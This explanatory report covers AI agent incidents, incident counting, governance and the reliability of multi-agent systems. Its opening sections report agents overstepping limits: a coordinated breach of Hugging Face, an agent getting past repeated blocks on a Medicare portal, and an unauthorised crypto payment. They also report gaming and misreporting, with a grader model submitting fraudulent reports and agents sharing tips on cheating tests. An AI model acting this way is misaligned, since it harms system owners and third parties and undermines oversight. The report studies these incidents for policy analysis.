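One explanation is that the agents had dangerous dispositions, meaning tendencies that a model acquires in training and carries across tasks. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but continued. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board considered telling OpenAI, and none did. OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

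Singh argues that saying the agents "went rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

Without the shared service, the same agents would have had far more trouble finding each other. If the monitor had been on and staff had been ready to act, OpenAI might have stopped them before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's later experiments also support the view that the agents' surroundings mattered, since the same models attacked infrastructure much less often with the standard product set-up. Those experiments were preliminary, though, and OpenAI ran them itself.

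Even a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of breaking out may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance, about 100 will break out. Cutting the chance to 0.01% lowers the expected number to one, but leaves a 63% chance that at least one agent breaks out. If that agent can share its method with the others, they may break out too.

The breach would probably also not have happened if OpenAI had kept the same surroundings but used agents that reliably stopped when a task was impossible or required unauthorised access. The evidence for this counterfactual is weaker, because nobody has rerun the test with differently trained agents. Only a minority of agents refused to take part after reading the message board. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

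Both factors therefore seem to have been necessary, like the two shortcomings behind the Tesla crash. They were also connected, because OpenAI's choices about the agents' environment in the spring helped produce the dispositions that caused trouble in the summer. The main model was in training in May and June, when agents could already reach the internet and leave each other messages without permission. Flaws in that environment gave agents chances to practise the behaviour, and training sometimes rewarded it.

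Changing the agent's surroundings was an easier way to prevent this breach than changing its dispositions, and OpenAI already had some of the missing safeguards. Dispositions matter more for what happens elsewhere, because a company can repair one test environment, but an agent that treats access controls as obstacles will encounter many others.

### The wider record

Similar behaviour has appeared in other settings and at other companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and it details them in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of the cases the agent both went beyond its task and was deceptive in some way, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have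 caught every case.

That is encouraging about monitoring, but the sample is far from random. METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared 2 anonymously. Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21, nearly half the total. A company that publishes more will have more incidents on such a list, even if its models behave no worse. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

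*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, on 26 June, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings.

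The problem also occurs outside OpenAI. The news agency AAP reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into nonpublic parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal after the site had repeatedly blocked it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, records that the agent read nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server. No personal Medicare information is known to have leaked. OpenAI notified the Australian government.

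This case weakens any explanation that relies only on the Hugging Face test. The agent had a research task, not a hacking exercise, and it still tried to get around a refusal. Its access to a live government site and the failure to stop it in time also contributed. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation.

Most failures in everyday use are probably much smaller. Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this.

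People can also use AI to attack systems deliberately. OpenAI expects these attackers to be faster, better coordinated and able to operate on a larger scale than people working without AI. But in its technical report, OpenAI says basic security measures, such as least privilege and keeping systems separate, are as vital as ever. This is the company's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the view that the harm a capable model does depends largely on its surroundings.

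Basic measures help only where organisations apply them, and many are slow to do so, as happened with the PHP fixes. Even installing every available update would not have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face case, because they used previously unknown software flaws. Stricter isolation and earlier detection might have stopped them.

### What do incident counts leave out?

A count of incidents depends on much more than how dangerous the agents are:

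*published incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share detected × share published*

OpenAI's 19 published cases are hard to interpret without the number of tasks its agents completed. They would amount to about one case per 53,000 tasks if the agents had completed a million, or one per 53 million if they had completed a billion. OpenAI has not published a total from which this rate could be calculated.

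Better detection can make a situation look worse when it has improved. In the invented example below, a company publishes every incident it finds:

| Year | Tasks | Incidents per task | Actual incidents | Share detected | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 20 million | 1 in 200,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 40 million | 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

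Published incidents rise fivefold between the first and second years, although each task becomes half as risky and the actual number of incidents stays the same. In the third year, agents get better at hiding what they do, and published incidents fall by more than half while actual incidents quadruple.

Changes in how OpenAI finds and discloses incidents may be affecting how many it reports. The company has extended its monitoring, searched old records for behaviour it previously missed, and changed what it publishes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that six cases released in September were the first under a new disclosure framework. The cluster of cases in May and June could mean that agents behaved worse then, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. Its later restrictions on internet access may also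 have prevented some incidents. The published cases alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Companies also have to decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI treated this as another example of misbehaviour it had already documented, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and announced it. OpenAI's explanation, according to SiliconANGLE, was that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour.

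The AI Incident Database added 109 entries between February and April 2026, but Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all of them describe events from those months. A graph of new entries over time would therefore partly show when editors added incidents rather than when the incidents happened.

Incident counts usually leave out near misses, in which an attempt fails or a safeguard stops it. A list shows one breach whether it followed 500 blocked attempts or none, but the first case suggests agents that often misbehave behind strong safeguards, and the second suggests weak safeguards. METR found more than 100 successful attempts by agents to cheat in its tests but listed only the 18 it considered most interesting. It thinks there were probably more attempts that failed.

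Alerts from a monitor can't replace a count of near misses. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that an alert means only that someone should review the agent's actions. The monitor can miss real problems and flag legitimate work.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many incidents nobody detected, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one monitor finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's incidents, so if the two work independently, it probably finds about half of all incidents. Since it found 30, the total is about 60. The monitors found 50 between them, which leaves about 10 undetected. But if both monitors are AI models with the same blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

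A count also gives every incident the same weight. The gym booking is one entry, and so is the Hugging Face breach, in which Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

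## What do company rules, laws and outside audits change?

Company rules, laws and outside audits change what AI companies do and disclose, but there is little evidence yet that they reduce harm. Many of the strictest measures are voluntary. OpenAI decided on its own to restart the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and later chose how much outside investigators could see.

Governance can lower risk in several ways:

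| What governance does | Why it could lower risk | A current example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays or limits a model | Leaves time to find faults and build defences | Company safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Mostly voluntary |
| Requires safeguards | Stops companies from saving money by leaving them out | EU AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Apply since August 2025 |
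| Forces disclosure | Lets customers, investors and regulators react | California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Lets outsiders check | Catches false or mistaken safety claims | Independent audits under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress |
| Makes companies pay for harm | Makes carelessness expensive | Ordinary negligence law | Applies, but largely untested for advanced AI |

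### Which rules are binding?

Anthropic's safety framework requires stronger testing, safeguards and security once a model crosses a defined capability threshold. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls such a threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule. Two equally capable models may need different treatment if, for example, attackers can already get a substitute for one of them.

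EU law requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. These duties apply whether or not the developer signs the voluntary Code of Practice. The law also presumes that a model has a large market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*.

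U.S. states have led in regulating AI so far, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for models.

In July, House members from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a separate plan for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen.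 Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Britain has no dedicated AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, largely with the developers' cooperation.

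### What can an outside check establish?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models improve faster than people can test and secure them, safeguards may fall behind.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

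The estimate rests mainly on a score that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's own figures for the earlier period were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

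Outsiders can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern if speed is part of the danger, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

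Even so, the check corrected the public record. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have fit a speed-up of 1.2, so it left out the most useful information, which was how close the figure was to two.

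In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it observed in current ones. The timing alone does not show that METR's review changed the company's decision.

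METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Anthropic agreed to these checks voluntarily, and another company could refuse them. METR also relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, which could make it reluctant to offend them. However, METR has openly criticised Anthropic and took no payment for the November assessment.

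With a legal right to audit, an auditor would not need the company's permission but would still need good evidence. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late unless companies record events as they happen and the verifiers are truly independent. Amodei proposes that the law also require companies to host outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. A regulator could read the redacted evidence in confidence, so a second group of experts could test METR's interpretation without helping Anthropic's competitors.

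### How much time does a training delay buy?

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

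The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. As a rough illustration, if the postponed run accounted for 6% of the progress still needed and everything else continued, holding it up for 42 days would postpone those capabilities by about two and a half days.

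Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after each new frontier model's training ends before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei proposes that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first. Waiting delays when each new model starts speeding up research, so the effect builds up over several generations.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
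|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

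Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues during the waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had earlier hoped pacing might provide.

These estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also describes the group's results as medians of wide distributions. The figures estimate how far a measure moves a date, not how much safer the world is when that date arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it moves the date by only two days, but a much longer delay might achieve little if the company uses the time badly.

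Critics differ on what should happen instead. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Amodei thinks a complete stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

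In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its CEO wanted to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

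### What do large companies disclose?

The companies that use AI also influence its risks, but many of the largest disclose nothing about those risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, searching their annual reports and other public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model classified the passages, and people checked the results.

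Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. This implies that about 65% of companies ranked 101 to 1,000 acknowledged none.

Companies rarely mentioned the risks that experts considered most severe. Almost none acknowledged dangerous capabilities or the risk that competition leads developers to neglect safety. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Companies in the sectors most vulnerable to a risk were more likely to mention it, but usually still didn't.

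The findings are about what companies disclose, so they do not show that 62% of large companies leave AI risks unmanaged. A company may manage a risk well without publishing anything about it, or may not act on a careful statement it has published. The sample also excludes companies that were not publicly listed at the end of 2025, including some of the most important AI developers.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, plus those relevant to their sector and role, and say which safeguard addresses each one. An insurer, for example, would have to explain how it prevents its AI agent from making wrongful payments, which is more useful to a regulator than a general promise to use AI responsibly.

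### Should anyone be able to download the model?

How a developer releases a model determines which safeguards it can apply later. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, block customers and withdraw a faulty version. If it publishes the weights, it gives up all three, and skilled users can remove the built-in safeguards. But publishing the weights also lets users keep sensitive data on their own computers, adapt the model and carry on working if a provider has an outage or changes its terms.

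Defenders sometimes need AI models they can run independently of commercial services. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, commercial AI services blocked its requests to process records of the attack because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own systems.

Commey's economic model asks whom a developer actually delays by withholding its weights. Skilled attackers might steal the model or use a foreign substitute, while a small hospital's security team may have no such option. Suppose an actor finds substitutes at a constant rate of *λ* per year. Then:

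*chance of still having no substitute after t years = e^(−λt)*

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute model are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, 39% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders still have no substitute after a year, so immediate release would give access to a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. But it would also help opportunistic attackers, who could not have got a comparable model any other way and may be numerous.

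A developer could instead give selected defenders the model first. This gives them a head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's baseline figures, the chance that they manage this in a one-year window is about 70%. If defenders are slow and attackers are fast, the chance can fall to 11%, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it.

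Commey compared four policies in 2,048 combinations of assumptions, counting benefits to users as well as harm:

| Release policy | Can the developer monitor and withdraw the model? | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access | Yes | 18% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | Only before public release | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | No | 44% |
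| Open weights with minimal restrictions | No | 7% |

These shares aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the assumptions rather than estimating them from data. Restricted access was best in 32% of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 8% with a narrower range. It was best more often where opportunistic misuse was severe, in 38% of combinations in the highest quarter of the misuse range but only 2.5% in the lowest.

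Withholding a model also gains less time as open models catch up. Commey cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that by July 2026 leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. But a published model is not always easy to use. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its open-weight Kimi K3. Nobody has yet measured how long particular attackers and defenders take to obtain and use a substitute, so Commey's model can show which factors matter but not which policy is best for a real release.

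### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Liability could correct companies' incentive to skip checks that mostly benefit other people. Companies may already face more liability than their voluntary promises suggest. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can use voluntary AI standards to decide what a careful company should have done.

In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, even though many other tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, an insurer might be liable for skipping an inexpensive check on its AI agent, even if its competitors skip it too.

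In early 2025 the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have created special liability rules for AI, but the AI Act's safety duties remain.

Liability deters catastrophes less than ordinary losses because a developer may go bankrupt before paying the full damages. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €500 billion of damage, for an average of €500 million a year. If the developer could pay at most €50 billion before going bankrupt, its own average cost is only €50 million a year. It would therefore lose money by spending €100 million a year on a safeguard that removes the risk, even though the safeguard would save society an average of €400 million a year after that expense.

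The nuclear industry has a similar problem. American law caps what nuclear operators must pay for radiological damage and uses insurance to compensate victims quickly. As Kierans and colleagues note, the cap does not limit the damage itself. Operators also remain liable if their poor security lets someone else cause harm, and Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to be similarly responsible for misuse.

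### The case against heavy regulation

Compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit that costs €2 million is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of €10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of €10 million. Heavy rules could therefore reduce the number of providers, and relying on fewer providers would make outages and shared faults more dangerous. To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act puts most of its requirements on the largest developers.

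Rules can also become outdated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws assume AI advances mainly through larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers. A threshold based on training computation could then miss a dangerous system and burden a harmless one.

Strict rules in one country may have little effect if development continues elsewhere. Restrictions can also benefit the companies that ask for them. Commey points out that a developer earns money from controlled access whether or not it improves security, so the developer may favour more restriction than society needs. Companies also have commercial motives for open release, such as undercutting a competitor's product.

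A government with the power to block models would have to decide difficult cases that the science of risk assessment cannot yet settle. Lifland expects these decisions to be contested, but still prefers that a government make them rather than companies, which would weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

Regulation does not always slow innovation. Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation and outside checks helped aviation innovate by making liability more predictable. Objections to regulation are strongest against detailed instructions on how to build AI, because those instructions may be wrong within a year. They are weaker against incident reporting, which costs comparatively little and provides information needed to write better rules.

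### When companies comply but harm does not fall

Suppose a law required a person to approve every payment that the insurer's agent makes. An inspector could confirm that a clerk had approved all 10,000 of last month's payments. But if clerks caught fraudulent payments only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about 86% of the fraud would still get through, even though the insurer had fully complied with the law.

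Other rules are easier to connect to results. In May 2026, an international meeting of scientists, officials and AI companies identified ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. An inspector can read an agent's permissions and test whether it can be interrupted. Judging human oversight would require testing the overseers, for instance by planting errors for them to catch. Methods for keeping groups of interacting agents stable are still being researched, so a rule requiring them could not yet be very specific.

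The evidence is better for climate reporting, where researchers could measure the harm directly and compare companies that had to report with companies that didn't. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite.

Both steps are harder for AI. Incident counts depend on how well companies detect and report failures. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and they sell them in many countries at once. Rules for the organisations that use AI would be easier to evaluate. If one country's insurers had to test their payment agents a year before another's, researchers could compare how many customers in each country lost money to wrong payments.

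## Do more capable models make the whole system safer or riskier?

More capable models make fewer mistakes on most tasks, and in some tests they are much harder to mislead. The whole system can still become riskier if many agents make the same mistake at once, or if companies give better agents more work than anyone can check. There is much more evidence about single agents than about groups.

### Agents on websites with their own interests

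In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested whether shopping agents follow a user's wishes on sites that push other products. They built nine simulated marketplaces, including ones for lodging, food delivery and general retail. Each task had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met the user's requirements. Agents attempted every task on a neutral version of the site and on a version with eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, urgency messages and costs that appear late in the purchase. The sites never gave false information, and the best product was always available.

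Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% of the time on the steering sites. Newer models resisted steering much better. On 20 retail tasks with steering, at low reasoning effort, OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 almost always failed, GPT-5.5 succeeded 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51.7% of the time. When Sol reasoned for longer, its success rate rose to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 also improved with more reasoning, but levelled off at about 50%.

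Those gains disappeared in a larger shop. Li and colleagues gave Sol, at high reasoning effort, five tasks with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. On the neutral site, it found the best product in 90% of runs. With steering, it never found the best product in 50 runs, and each time it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

A different harness recovered most of the loss. It made the model write down the user's criteria before browsing and gave it a tool for checking the evidence before buying. Sol's score in the large shop rose from 0% to 80% with this harness, but only to 13.3% when much the same advice was given in a prompt. The harness did little for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, which scored 4.2% on the easier retail tasks. Good results therefore required both a capable model and a suitable harness.

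The main tests used all eight sales techniques at once, so the figures do not estimate how often agents fail on real sites. Even so, sponsored listings alone cut Sol's score at low effort from 100% to 63.3% on the 20 retail tasks.

### Agents with faulty information

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link between capability and robustness in *AgentPerturb*, where they damaged the information agents work from. They gave ten models 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one covering office work in banking, consulting and law, and the other software tools. They altered each task in 12 ways, each time removing something from the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions, or adding something irrelevant or wrong to one of them. Every altered task could still be solved, though the agent sometimes had to ask the user for a missing fact.

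The damage lowered models' scores by an average of 21.8% on the office tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the other seven on average. But across all ten, the link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant, and similarly capable models could differ greatly in robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a general index of capability, yet on the office tasks Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. Flash had scored higher than Pro on the undamaged tasks, so a company choosing between them on that score would have picked the less robust model.

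Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which Flash failed a damaged task after solving the original. In 27 of them, its output never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13, it accepted a false value and carried it through to the final answer.

### Do better agents behave more reliably?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability separately from average success. They test whether an agent gets the same result each time, handles faults and rewordings, can predict its own failures, and avoids serious harm when it fails. The study first appeared in February 2026, and its current version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on customer service tasks and barely visible on open-ended research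 tasks.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated:

*consistency on a task = (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another solves each task in four runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A company can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail at any task on any run.

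An agent that always succeeds would also score 1, so enough capability would eventually make models consistent. The tested models were not close to that point. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters, so the small overall gain doesn't include the clear improvement in safety. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence also matched their results better.

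An agent needs to be more reliable when no person reviews its work. Princeton's summary, *Key Findings*, accepts moderate reliability for a coding assistant whose output people check, but calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for an agent that acts alone. If companies respond to better models by removing the reviewer, those models will need to be more reliable than the ones they replace.

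### Why the single-agent results differ

The studies mostly disagree because they measure different things. CAVEAT counts correct purchases, so better searching and comparing raise the score directly. AgentPerturb measures how much of its own score a model loses, and the consistency measure ignores how many tasks an agent can solve. A model can improve a great deal on CAVEAT without improving on the other two.

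The choice of models also matters. CAVEAT's clearest trend is across several generations of one company's models. Xu and colleagues compared ten fairly recent models from seven companies, with capability scores between 41 and 63. With so few models and such a narrow range, their test could easily have missed a moderate link.

The kind of problem may matter too. In the small shop, all the facts an agent needed were on the site, so longer reasoning and searching could find them. A false tool description often produces no error message, and an agent with no reason to doubt it may use its extra reasoning to work carefully from a false premise. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

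### Why errors may not cancel out

If many agents make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether this happens with AI traders. It divides each trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The other part, which may reflect recent trends, the trader's cash or a news story, acts like an error in the market price, even if the trader had sensible reasons for it.

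Suppose there are *N* agents, each with an error variance of *s*², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*. Variance measures how widely errors scatter around their average. To find the variance of the group's average error, add up the variance of every agent and the shared variation of every pair, then divide by *N*²:

*variance of the average = [N × s² + N × (N − 1) × r × s²] ÷ N²*

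This simplifies to:

*variance of the average = (1 − r) × s² ÷ N + r × s²*

The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second, *r* × *s*², does not depend on *N*, so adding agents cannot bring the total below it.

Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Those figures give:

| Number of agents | Variance with this correlation | Variance if errors were independent |
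|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Ten correlated agents have more than five times the variance of ten independent ones, and slightly more variance than just two independent agents. Increasing the number of correlated agents from ten to a hundred barely reduces the variance.

### Does capability raise the floor?

To test whether more capable models make more similar errors, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared all 21 pairs. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation, so a market may gain little protection from using several suppliers.

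The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could affect the whole trend. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their measured correlation even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

A higher correlation may not raise the floor, because better models may also make smaller errors. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the variance of one agent's errors falls from 0.020 to 0.010, the floor drops from 0.006 to 0.005. If the variance falls only to 0.015, the floor rises to 0.0075. Ross and colleagues recognise both effects but report a single floor for their models as a group. Their data support the claim that errors become more alike, but don't show whether the shared part of the error gets larger.

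### Sound and false information in a simulated market

Similar behaviour among AI agents can be useful when it is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. The random traders ignored the true value altogether, so they were easy to improve on.

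The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments said that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The average gap between price and true value grew with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AI agents, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

With neutral commentary, every order pushed the price towards the true value. With false commentary, 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so. Sonnet, the strongest of the three on general benchmarks, traded in the wrong direction more than half the time. Similarly, in the memory tests, larger models were the most easily misled by an outdated note with a false date. However, the trading test covered only three models, which is far too few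 to establish a trend.

The "can" in the paper's title is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. Each condition had only five simulated runs with sound information and three with false information. Real traders can consult several sources and hold many assets, and exchanges can suspend trading. The false commentary also gave instructions, so the test was more like an attack than ordinary bad news. Most importantly, all the AI traders in a run were copies of one model. The experiment therefore shows that shared false information is dangerous, but not that rising correlation between different companies' models increases the danger.

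### Do better models copy each other less?

Agents can also fail together because they imitate each other, and capability seems to help here. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs after reading the lyrics. Only some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. The study used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each with its own invented background and musical tastes.

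When agents could see the counts, songs that gained an early lead by chance tended to keep it, and parallel groups ended up with different hits. The counts influenced more capable models less. When the songs appeared in order of popularity, the rank correlation between a model's capability and its drift from independent judgement was −0.85. GPT-5 drifted about as much as people had in an earlier experiment with a similar design, while the small Gemma 3 4B drifted more than eight times as far.

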